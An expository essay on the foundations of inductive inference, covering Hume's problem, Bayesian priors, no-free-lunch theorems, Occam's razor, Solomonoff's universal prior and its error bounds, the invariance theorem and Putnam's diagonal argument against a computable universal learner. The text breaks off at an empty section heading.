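# Occam's razor and the universal prior as foundations for induction, and where they fail

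## Why induction needs a starting assumption

Inductive reasoning uses observed cases to draw conclusions about unobserved ones, such as predicting tomorrow's sunrise from past sunrises or the next patient's outcome from a sample of patients. Unlike deductive reasoning, which mathematicians use in proofs, it doesn't guarantee a true conclusion from true premises. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have long looked for a general rule that determines how much confidence a given set of observations warrants. One well-known candidate is the universal prior, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives some initial probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more for shorter programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, wrote that Solomonoff had arguably solved the problem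 of formalising optimal induction, whereas Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concluded that there can be no universal method of prediction. Their disagreement stems from a much older question about whether anyone can learn from experience without first assuming something.

### Hume's problem

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter published in 1748, David Hume granted that everyone expects the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves have, but he asked what reasoning supports this inference. He held that all such inferences assume that the future will resemble the past, so he looked for an argument for that assumption.

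Hume recognised two kinds of argument, demonstrations and arguments from experience. A demonstration, like a proof in geometry, establishes something whose denial would be a contradiction. No demonstration can show that the future will resemble the past, because "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". We can coherently imagine snow that tastes of salt, or a morning when the sun fails to rise. The obvious argument from experience is that the future has resembled the past so far and will therefore continue to do so. But this inference already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so Hume wrote that to argue this way is "evidently going in a circle".

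Some philosophers accept that the argument for induction is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes their defence that using a rule to argue for its own reliability is different from assuming the conclusion as a premise, and that nobody can justify deduction without using deduction either. But a perverse rule, such as always expecting the usual pattern to break, can be defended in the same way. This rule has mostly failed so far, so anyone who follows it should expect it to mostly succeed from now on. David Papineau, one of the defenders, concedes that the circular argument cannot persuade a sceptic. He values it as a check that the beliefs of people who already reason inductively are coherent, but this does not help anyone who has yet to choose a rule.

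### Bayes' rule and the prior

Perhaps Hume's standard was too high, and it would be enough to show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. The standard tool for that is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. A reasoner starts with a prior, the probabilities given to the hypotheses before seeing any data. On seeing evidence E, the reasoner moves to the posterior, the probabilities given E:

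P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if hypothesis H is true, and P(E) is the average of P(E | H) over all hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities.

Suppose a box of balls is either 90 per cent white or 50 per cent white, and the reasoner gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. The probability that the first ball is white is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it is white, the posterior for the first hypothesis is 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64. If the ball then goes back into the box, the probability that the next draw is white is about 0.76, up from 0.70 before the reasoner saw the first ball.

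Everything in that calculation follows from the rules of probability except the list of hypotheses and their priors, and the result depends heavily on both. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a box of black and white balls in which the proportion of white could be anything, and gave every proportion equal prior weight. After 90 white balls in 100 draws, his formula puts the chance of another white at 91/102, about 0.89. Suppose we instead give equal weight to every possible sequence of colours. Of the sequences that begin with those 100 draws, as many continue with white as with black, so the chance of white is still one half, and no number of further draws will change it. Both priors weight all the alternatives equally, but the alternatives are proportions in the first case and sequences in the second.

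Most philosophers have given up looking for a prior that pure reason dictates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and difficulties like these are one reason. In what Sterkenburg calls the establishment view, a prior expresses the reasoner's inductive assumptions, which nobody can justify in any absolute sense.

### Counting the possibilities

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a family of results about learning machines, now called the no-free-lunch theorems. The simplest version can be proved by counting alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The function can be written as a table with 19 rows. A learner sees three of the rows, in which 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what 0 maps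 to.

Sixteen rows are still blank, and each can hold any of 19 values, so 19<sup>16</sup> functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the data. For each possible answer at input 0, the other fifteen rows remain free, so 19<sup>15</sup> of these functions (about 15 quintillion) give that answer. A learner who began by giving all functions equal probability therefore gives each of the 19 answers a probability of 1/19, the same as before seeing any data. More data would not help, because even with eighteen rows filled in, 19 functions remain, one for each value of the last row. In general, for n inputs and k possible outputs, m observations leave k<sup>n−m</sup> functions, of which k<sup>n−m−1</sup> predict any given output at any given unseen input.

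Most people would answer 0 without hesitation, because the function f<sub>1</sub>(x) = x fits. So does

f<sub>2</sub>(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where the arithmetic wraps round after 18 as a clock's does after 12. The product vanishes at the three observed inputs, so f<sub>2</sub> matches all the data, yet it sends 0 to 9.

Choosing from a small family of functions protects a learner against fitting the data by luck, but it doesn't show which small family contains the truth. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning machines, seems to give a reason to distrust f<sub>2</sub>. It is one of 130,321 cubics, enough to pass through any three points, so its fit proves little. There are only 361 straight-line functions, so it is more impressive when one of them fits three points. But the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also number 361, and f<sub>2</sub> is one of them. This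 second family seems rigged because somebody chose its leading terms after looking at the data. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what, apart from our prior liking for straight lines, makes it rigged for a reader who meets both families at once, and they find nothing, because the situation is formally symmetric.

One objection is that this argument depends on treating all functions as equally likely, an assumption Rathmanner and Hutter call absurd for the real world. If every raven so far has been black, nobody thinks the next is just as likely to be white. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, partly agree with the objection. Wolpert read his theorems as showing that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and their smallest example shows why. Someone tries to predict whether breakfast will be tasty on each of three mornings. There are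 eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting from the days before. Every rule is right on all three mornings in one history, wrong on all three in another, wrong once in three histories and wrong twice in the other three. If the histories are weighted equally, all the rules therefore have the same average accuracy. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that weighting them equally assumes a world in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gave no good reason to assume that.

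A weaker statement still holds, and it needs no averaging. Any rule that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In the example above, a learner who answers 0 does badly if the truth is f<sub>2</sub>, and one who answers 9 does badly if the truth is f<sub>1</sub>. Every such rule therefore has what computer scientists call an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some possibilities over others.

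### Why past success does not supply the bias

Experience with earlier problems does not remove the need for a starting assumption. Straight lines may have worked on those problems, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to the inference that they will work on the next one. There are 19<sup>19</sup> different functions on the 19 values. If each function has a number, a lifetime of problems can be written as a table with one row per problem, giving the number of the correct function. Even if a learner has seen the first thousand rows and found a straight line in every one, the tables that agree with those rows divide evenly over all 19<sup>19</sup> possible entries for the next row. This is a counting version of Hume's objection that justifying induction by its past success is circular.

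Wolpert also moved the argument up a level, but to support the sceptic. If someone rejects equal weights because the real world has structure, he argued, as many alternative weightings favour method A over method B as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this counts all weightings equally, which repeats the disputed assumption at the higher level. Moving up a level therefore seems to help neither side, since it cannot establish the uniformity the sceptic needs or the order the optimist needs.

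Evolution looks like a more promising source, since it began with organisms that knew nothing and ended with ones that learn rather well. Ebtekar and colleagues test the idea on a toy model with an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed function on the 19 values. Each day brings a single input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that same number. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, and the fourth day's input is new. If the original population contained all functions in equal shares, the survivors' functions are evenly divided among the 19 possible outputs for the new input. So 18 in 19 of the survivors die, the same rate as if they had guessed, and the population cannot adapt. Selection here is equivalent to Bayes' rule, with the first generation as the prior.

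In real first generations, all functions were surely not equally common. One suggestion is that molecules form simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones, so functions that a small circuit can compute were common from the start. This may well partly explain why living things can learn. It doesn't answer Hume, because we know about molecules only by induction. In this account, too, the bias existed before selection began.

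Sterkenburg and Grünwald think all this is acceptable. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies, and mathematicians can prove that a method does well relative to whatever model it receives. Bayes' rule is one such method, and the prior is part of what the user supplies. This answer is reasonable for a statistician who knows the subject, but it leaves open what a learner should do when facing an arbitrary problem without a model.

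### Occam's razor

The traditional advice is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. This is Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss it alongside an older principle from Epicurus, that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the observations. A prior can satisfy both principles by giving every hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more.

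That requires some definition of "simple", and the obvious ones soon fail. Counting the powers of x favours f<sub>1</sub> over f<sub>2</sub>, as it should. But it fails for the function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten, which is easy to state. That function returns 0 for ten inputs and 10 for the other nine, so a polynomial that matches it must have degree at least ten, which makes it far more complicated than f<sub>2</sub> by this measure.

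Which description is simpler also depends on the vocabulary we start with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but we would expect emeralds examined afterwards to be green under the first description and blue under the second. "Green" seems simpler to us because we have to mention a date to define "grue". But people who grew up with "grue", and with a matching word for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise, would have to mention a date to define "green".

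For any prior, one can devise a code that gives short names to the hypotheses with high prior probability and long names to the rest. If simplicity is measured by the length of a hypothesis's name in that code, the prior gives simpler hypotheses more probability. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" in this sense is a catch-all term for any preference we happen to have.

Even if we agreed on a measure of simplicity, we would still need a reason to think the simpler hypothesis is true. That the razor has served science well is an argument from past success, and that nature is simple is a claim about unobserved nature, so both defences already rely on induction. Arithmetic gives the razor a little support. Probabilities sum to one, so at most a thousand rival hypotheses can each have a probability of a thousandth or more. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, their probabilities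 must therefore approach zero along any list of them. Any language has only finitely many short descriptions, so nearly all the hypotheses with negligible probability have long ones. Everyone therefore favours the early entries on some list, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which list, or imply that the truth is near the top of it. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything even in Solomonoff's theory, where he attributes the provable reliability of the predictions to how many hypotheses the prior covers.

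### Programs, universal machines and bits

Solomonoff made the list definite by writing hypotheses as computer programs. A program here is a finite string of 0s and 1s that makes a Turing machine produce an output. Turing machines are idealised computers with a fixed set of rules and unlimited memory. Different machines read the same string differently, so measuring length meaningfully requires a common language. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that some machines are universal. Given the code number of any other machine, followed by an input for it, a universal machine simulates that machine on that input. One universal machine can therefore run every program, and choosing one fixes the language in which length is measured. The description length of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen machine produce it.

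A length in bits corresponds to a probability, which halves with each added bit. A fair coin, for example, produces any particular string of ten bits with probability 1/1024. Any prior weight can also be expressed in bits, as minus its base-two logarithm. A weight of 1/2 is one bit and a weight of 1/1024 is ten, so ten more bits always make a hypothesis about a thousand times less probable.

Under a uniform prior over the functions that could fill the 19-row table, each function takes about 81 bits to specify, and the learner never learns anything about the blank rows. Suppose instead that a learner uses a language in which f<sub>1</sub> has a ten-bit description, gives f<sub>1</sub> a weight of 1/1024, and spreads the remaining weight evenly over all the functions. The three observations are certain if f<sub>1</sub> is true, but have a probability of 1 in 19³, or 1 in 6,859, under the even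 spread. They therefore provide nearly 13 bits of evidence for f<sub>1</sub>, which is more than its initial ten-bit disadvantage. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of f<sub>1</sub> are now 6.7 to 1, so the learner is 87 per cent sure of it. If f<sub>2</sub> had the ten-bit description instead, as it might on a machine with that cubic among its basic instructions, the same three observations would leave the learner 87 per cent sure of f<sub>2</sub> and expecting a 9.

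## Solomonoff's universal prior and what it guarantees, 1964 to 1978

In the last example, the learner's confidence came from a ten-bit description that somebody had chosen to give one function. Solomonoff instead used a universal machine to set the weights of all hypotheses at once. He had joined Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, full time in about 1958. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the company was funded mainly by the military. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described four models of induction, one of which bases the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. He wrote in the abstract that he was presenting few rigorous results, and he was not certain that all four models were equivalent. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov,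 later gave the theory a rigorous foundation in his dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (1971), and Solomonoff proved the main error bound in 1978.

The theory deals only with predicting bits that arrive one at a time. Before each bit, the learner states a probability for 0 and for 1. The learner only watches, and an agent whose actions affect the data needs additional theory. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other inductive problems reduce to predicting sequences. For example, the puzzle about the function on 19 values becomes a sequence if we write each input followed by its output, all in binary. The sequence is 4, 4, 8, 8, 11, 11, 0, and the learner must predict the next bits.

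### Random programs

The construction needs a machine that reads its input one bit at a time and occasionally writes an output bit, which it can never erase. Computer scientists call this a monotone machine, because further input can only lengthen the output. A universal monotone machine reads another monotone machine's code followed by that machine's input, so it has to recognise where the code ends. Levin wrote every bit of the code twice and then added 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. Stating the code's length first, instead of doubling the whole code, shortens the encoding of a 1,000-bit code from 2,002 bits to about 1,020.

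Now let a fair coin supply the input. Most of the time the machine will do nothing interesting, but every finite string x has some chance of appearing at the start of its output. That chance is the probability that the universal prior gives to x, written M(x):

M(x) = the sum of 2<sup>−length(p)</sup> over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program of ten bits contributes 2<sup>−10</sup> because that is the chance that the first ten tosses produce it. "Minimal" means that the program would no longer print x if we removed its last bit. Without this condition we would count the same tosses more than once, since a program that prints x still prints it when more bits are added to the end. If a string had just four minimal programs, of 10, 12, 12 and 15 bits, its probability would be 1/1024 + 2/4096 + 1/32768, or about 0.0015, and the ten-bit program would contribute about two-thirds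 of it. The probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Coin tossing produces all programs of the same length with equal probability, yet M strongly favours regular strings. A million tosses will almost never all come up heads, but a program that prints ones forever may need only a few dozen tosses to come up a particular way. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can have a program that short. Levin proved that −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) stays close to the length of the shortest program that computes the digits of x. If that program has 1,000 bits, the two numbers differ by at most about 20, plus a constant that does not depend on the string.

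Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, since we start out indifferent between programs and end up preferring simple outputs. But Sterkenburg points out that the coin need not be fair, because biased coins lead to exactly the same family of priors. If the coin gives a one 90 per cent of the time, a program of 100 ones has a chance of about 1 in 38,000, compared with 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> for a fair coin. Length alone therefore no longer determines a program's weight, yet every prior we can build with the biased coin also arises from a fair coin and some other universal machine. This is partly why he doubts that the preference for short programs plays any role in the theory.

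### The same prior as a list of weighted hypotheses

M can also be written as an average over hypotheses. Suppose the tosses happen to begin with the code of a machine T. From then on the universal machine imitates T, and the tosses that T receives are still fair, so the output has whatever distribution T produces from random input. Let h(x) be the probability that T's output begins with x, and let w be the chance that the tosses begin with T's code. Adding up over all machines gives

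M(x) = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>(x) + w<sub>3</sub>h<sub>3</sub>(x) + …

Leon Lang derives this equation in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, where it holds exactly. The equation expresses the universal prior as an ordinary Bayesian prior whose hypotheses are the machines, with more weight on those with shorter codes.

The hypotheses can be deterministic or probabilistic. A machine that ignores its input and prints ones forever represents the hypothesis "all ones". A machine that copies its input to its output represents a fair coin. One that reads two bits at a time and prints a 1 unless both are 0 represents a coin that lands heads three times in four. Because the copying machine is simple, a fair coin is a simple hypothesis, even though almost none of the sequences it produces have short programs.

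Many presentations, including Rathmanner and Hutter's, use slightly different weights, giving each hypothesis h a weight of 2^(-K(h)), where K(h) is its description length. The resulting mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor. We can also split the same prior over sequences into weighted hypotheses in several ways, as Lang explains in reply to a reader. Take the hypotheses "all zeros", "all ones" and "one coin toss decides between all zeros and all ones". If each gets a weight of 1/3, every sequence has the same probability as it would if "all zeros" and "all ones" each got 1/2, but the hypothesis "all ones" has probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. So the posterior probability of a hypothesis depends partly on how we split the prior, even though the split doesn't affect the prediction of the next bit.

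Conversely, according to Sterkenburg's *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), every universal mixture of this kind equals the prior of some universal machine fed with fair coin tosses. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the weights.

### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print x and then never print anything else, because they get stuck in a loop or go on calculating without result. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so

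M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).

With an ordinary probability distribution, M(x0) and M(x1) would add up to M(x). A function that allows their sum to be less than M(x) is called a semi-measure. Suppose that M(x) is 0.10, M(x1) is 0.06 and M(x0) is 0.02. The predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to programs that output x and then nothing more.

We can't exclude such programs, because no general method can distinguish a program that has stopped printing from one that is about to resume. Solomonoff instead rescaled the two probabilities at every step so that they add up to one, which in this example makes them 0.75 and 0.25. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), he justified this particular rescaling on the grounds that it makes the guaranteed bound on the prediction errors as small as possible.

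Some authors would rather keep the missing probability and interpret it. Lang compares it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that bit sequences can represent any problem, because a sequence could then represent the end of the universe too. He treats semi-measures mainly as a technical device, needed because of what Levin proved about them.

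### Levin's theorem

Levin found that the distributions a monotone machine can produce from random input are exactly those that a computer can approximate from below. To approximate M(x), the computer runs all programs in turn, giving each a little more time on every round, and adds 2<sup>−length(p)</sup> to a running total whenever it finds another minimal program p that prints x. The total never falls and it approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing at any stage. Levin called such distributions semi-computable, to distinguish them from computable ones, whose values a program can calculate to any accuracy we ask for.

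He then proved that one semi-computable distribution, R, is universal. For every other semi-computable distribution Q, there is a constant C such that C × R(x) is at least Q(x) for every string x. The proof uses the self-delimiting codes described above. Q comes from some machine with a code number. If we put the doubled code in front of any input that makes this machine print x, the universal machine also prints x. The prefix reduces the probability of those inputs by a fixed factor, which depends on the code and not on x. In Levin's numbering, machine number 1,000 has a nine-bit code and a 20-bit prefix, so R gives every string at least about a millionth of the probability that this machine gives it.

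This property is called dominance. If a hypothesis h on the list has weight w, then M(x) ≥ w × h(x) for every string x. This follows from the mixture formula, because a sum of positive terms can't be smaller than any one of them. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the inequality with the explicit factor 2<sup>−K(h)</sup>.

Levin remarked that no computable distribution, by contrast, dominates all the other computable ones, and he gave this as one of his reasons for introducing the larger class of semi-computable distributions. The universal prior is itself one of the semi-computable hypotheses it averages over, but no program can calculate its predictions exactly.

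### Regret on any sequence

Dominance leads directly to the theory's main guarantee. To state it we need a way to score predictions. Suppose that a predictor pays −log<sub>2</sub> p bits whenever it gave probability p to the bit that then arrived, which is the same conversion as for prior weights. Certainty in the right answer therefore costs nothing. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total cost of predicting a whole string x with M is −log<sub>2</sub> M(x), and the total cost of predicting it with the hypothesis h is −log<sub>2</sub> h(x). The regret of M against h is the difference between the two. If h has weight w, then

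regret = −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) + log<sub>2</sub> h(x) = log<sub>2</sub> [h(x) / M(x)] ≤ log<sub>2</sub> [h(x) / (w × h(x))] = −log<sub>2</sub> w.

The universal prior dominates every hypothesis in its mixture, meaning that it assigns any sequence at least the hypothesis's probability for that sequence multiplied by the hypothesis's weight. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1024, the universal prior's total log loss can therefore exceed that hypothesis's by at most ten bits, however long the sequence runs.

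The proof makes no assumption about where the sequence comes from, and no hypothesis on the list has to be true. The bound holds even if an opponent who knows the predictor chooses every bit to make it predict badly. If some program predicts a stock price or a river level well, M will do as well on the same data, to within a fixed number of bits.

This is compatible with the no-free-lunch results, because the bound is weak when the hypothesis has little weight. For a hypothesis that takes a million bits to specify, the bound allows a regret of a million bits, and a predictor that answered 50 per cent every time would have no more regret than that over the first million places. Sterkenburg also warns that the mixture may never settle on the right probabilities for a particular sequence, even if some predictor on the list eventually gives them. The theorem limits only the total regret, which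 can be spread over many predictions or fall on one. A limit of ten bits allows ten predictions in which M gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 while h is certain of it, or a single prediction in which M gives it 1/1024.

### Solomonoff's bound on prediction error

Scores in bits don't directly show how far the stated probabilities are from the correct ones. For that there has to be a correct probability, so suppose now that a source generates the bits according to some computable probability distribution. The source may be a strict rule, a biased coin, or a process in which each bit depends on all the earlier ones. At each place t, let b<sub>t</sub> be the source's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let a<sub>t</sub> be the universal prior's. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

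the expected value of (a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>)² + (a<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>)² + … is at most ½ ln(1/w),

where w is the weight of the source and ln is the natural logarithm. With a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup> the limit is about 0.35 × K.

Lang gives a proof that uses only dominance and a standard inequality. By that inequality, the squared difference at each place is at most half the expected extra log loss, in natural logarithms, from using a<sub>t</sub> when the right probability is b<sub>t</sub>. The expected extra losses at all the places add up to the expected regret on the whole string. Regret is at most ln(1/w) on every string, so the expected sum of the squared differences is at most half of ln(1/w). Rathmanner and Hutter give a limit twice as large, K ln 2, because they count the error on the 0 as well as the error on the 1.

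If the source has a 100-bit description, the expected total squared error is at most 34.7 over an infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 in the stated probability adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can be wrong by at least 0.1 at no more than 3,466 places, and by at least 0.5 at no more than 138. Because the expected total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero with probability one. This holds for every computable source, including one that an adversary picked, and the source need not have come from random coin tosses.

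Solomonoff wrote that the errors in individual bits must decrease faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data. This is true at most positions but not necessarily at all of them, because a finite total error still allows occasional large errors if they become rare enough. For deterministic sources, Rathmanner and Hutter state more carefully that the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability above 1 − 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of positions t.

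Convergence "with probability one" also leaves out some sequences, whose total probability is zero. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures*, Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal prior and a sequence on which its predictions never converge to those of a computable source, although the sequence passes every computable test for having come from that source. Peter Gács proved convergence for the version that is not rescaled, and Hutter extended the result from bits to any finite alphabet.

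K in this bound measures the complexity of the whole source, including behavior that hasn't yet appeared in the data. Solomonoff gave the example of a question-answering system that is asked about algebra until its errors are small, then suddenly asked about linguistics. We wouldn't expect it to stay accurate, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. A source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra, so the bound on total error was larger from the start, and the errors on algebra accounted for only part of it.

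### Changing the machine

All these weights depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length in bits of the code that makes U imitate V. Any program for V becomes a program for U once we put that code in front of it, so

K<sub>U</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>V</sub>(x) + c for every x,

where K<sub>U</sub> and K<sub>V</sub> are the description lengths on the two machines. The same argument with U and V exchanged gives a bound in the other direction, with its own constant. Programmers know the idea from compilers and interpreters. A program written in one language will run on a system built for another if we supply an interpreter, and the interpreter has the same length whatever program we run on it.

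Levin credited the theorem to Kolmogorov and, independently, Solomonoff, and called it the central result that prompted all later work on the subject. For Kolmogorov it meant that the complexity of a string was a property of the string itself, up to a constant. Sterkenburg names Gregory Chaitin as the third independent founder of algorithmic information theory, the field that grew out of this work.

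The coin-tossing picture gives the corresponding result for the priors. With probability 2<sup>−c</sup>, the random input to U begins with the code for V, which makes U behave exactly like V. Hence M<sub>U</sub>(x) is at least 2<sup>−c</sup> × M<sub>V</sub>(x), and predicting with U leads to a regret of at most c bits relative to predicting with V. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the regret averages at most a hundredth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. Over the first hundred predictions the theorem guarantees nothing useful, and it sets no upper limit on c. Solomonoff saw the freedom to choose the machine as an opportunity, because a researcher who already knows something about a problem can build short names for the useful concepts into the machine, which shortens the description of the source and reduces the expected error.

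### Hypotheses that have agreed so far

A small example illustrates the bounds. Suppose that on some machine the hypothesis "all ones" has a weight of 2<sup>−5</sup>, "1,000 ones, then zeros" has 2<sup>−20</sup>, and a fair coin has 2<sup>−3</sup>. We ignore the other hypotheses, which have the rest of the weight. The data so far are 20 ones.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of 20 ones | Product | Share after 20 ones |
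|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 2<sup>−5</sup> | 1 | 2<sup>−5</sup> | 0.99997 |
| 1,000 ones, then zeros | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 1 | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 0.00003 |
| Fair coin | 2<sup>−3</sup> | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−23</sup> | 0.000004 |

The coin hypothesis was the most probable at first, four times as probable as "all ones". Each 1 observed halves its probability relative to the other two hypotheses, because both predicted a 1 with certainty. The coin is level with "all ones" after two ones, and with "1,000 ones, then zeros" after seventeen. Learning from data should work this way, and here it takes only a few observations.

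By contrast, the odds of "all ones" against "1,000 ones, then zeros" start at 2<sup>15</sup> to 1, or 32,768 to 1, and are the same after 20 ones and after 1,000. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they give different probabilities to what we observe, and these two make the same prediction at each of the first 1,000 places. Up to that point, the learner's preference between them comes entirely from the prior.

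The predictions of "all ones" and "1,000 ones, then zeros" first differ at place 1,001. If a 1 arrives, "1,000 ones, then zeros" is ruled out. If a 0 arrives, "all ones" is ruled out, and the learner, who had given the 0 a probability of about 1 in 32,769, loses 15 bits. With only these three hypotheses in the mixture, the loss over the first 1,000 places is about 2.3 bits, so the total is about 17.3 bits, within the 20-bit regret bound for "1,000 ones, then zeros". From place 1,002 onwards the learner is practically certain of zeros and loses almost nothing more. Nearly all of the regret came from one prediction, which the learner made with great confidence after seeing 1,000 ones in a row.

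The universal prior contains a hypothesis like this for every place the switch could occur. Specifying a typical place n takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, so later switches tend to be less probable, although a round number such as 1,000 can have a shorter description than its neighbours. Levin added up the probabilities of these hypotheses and found that after n identical symbols, the chance that the next one differs is typically around 1/n, give or take logarithmic factors. The Sun has risen every day for 10,000 years, but he warned that the chance of it failing to rise tomorrow would be around 1 in 3,650,000 only if we knew nothing else about it.

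The 15 bits that favor "all ones" in the example are the extra bits needed to describe a switch and where it happens. If the two weights were exchanged, as they might be on another machine, the learner would be equally sure of a 0 after the same thousand ones. If the ones then continued, the mistake would add 15 bits to the learner's loss, and the regret against "all ones" would still be within its limit of 20 bits.

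## Two limits on the ideal: no computable universal learner, and no neutral language

Solomonoff's guarantees apply to a predictor that no computer can run exactly. They also hold for every universal machine, even though two machines can lead to opposite predictions from the same data. A better construction can't remove the first problem, because no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, the year before Solomonoff's paper appeared. There is also no agreed way to choose the machine, and the usual answers to the two problems conflict.

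### Putnam's proof

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define the degree to which any body of evidence confirms any prediction. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) reconstructs two conditions that Putnam thought such a definition had to meet. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the probability that the pattern holds in the next case should eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, we should be able to calculate the probabilities, because otherwise the definition doesn't give anyone a method to follow.

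No predictor meets both conditions. Suppose a program takes any finite string of bits and calculates the probability that the next bit is a 1. We can use it to write a sequence one bit at a time, running the program on the bits written so far. If the calculated probability is above one half, we write a 0. Otherwise we write a 1.

A computer can follow these instructions, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it fails the first condition. We assumed only that the predictor was computable, so every computable predictor fails in the same way. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence.

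Laplace's rule is a good test case. After s ones in n bits, it assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being a 1.

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit we write | Probability he gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is the simple alternating sequence 101010…, which the rule never learns because it counts ones and zeros but ignores their order. We could repair it by giving half the weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that ones and zeros alternate, starting with a 1. The repaired predictor assigns probability 3/4 to the first bit being a 1, so Putnam's recipe now begins with a 0, which rules out the alternating hypothesis, and continues 0110101010… We could add that sequence to the mixture, but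 the new mixture would have its own sequence that it never learns.

These sequences can be simple, because a program for one consists of the predictor's own program and a few extra lines. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 200, the universal prior's total loss on the sequence is at most about 10,200 bits, however long the sequence runs. The predictor loses at least one bit at every place, so it loses at least a million bits over the first million places.

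Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, apply the same construction to the universal prior M to show that it isn't computable. If M were computable, the sequence that defeats it would be computable too, and would have some positive weight w in the mixture. By dominance, M would then give every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least w. But the sequence is constructed so that each new bit at least halves this probability. After t bits it is at most 2<sup>−t</sup>, which eventually falls below any positive w.

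Carnap was not persuaded that a method should learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a sequence in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He had argued that existing scientific methods could establish this law if it were true, so a reconstruction of those methods should too. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each case depends on a fixed number of cases just before it.

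Putnam also thought that scientists could get around his own theorem by accepting the earliest-proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually settle on it. But this method needs a supply of hypotheses. Sterkenburg, following an earlier criticism by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, points out that no computer can generate a supply that includes every computable pattern and nothing that fails to make predictions. The method can therefore cover every computable pattern only if it is itself incomputable, and a Bayesian with access to the same complete supply would do just as well.

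### Approximating from below

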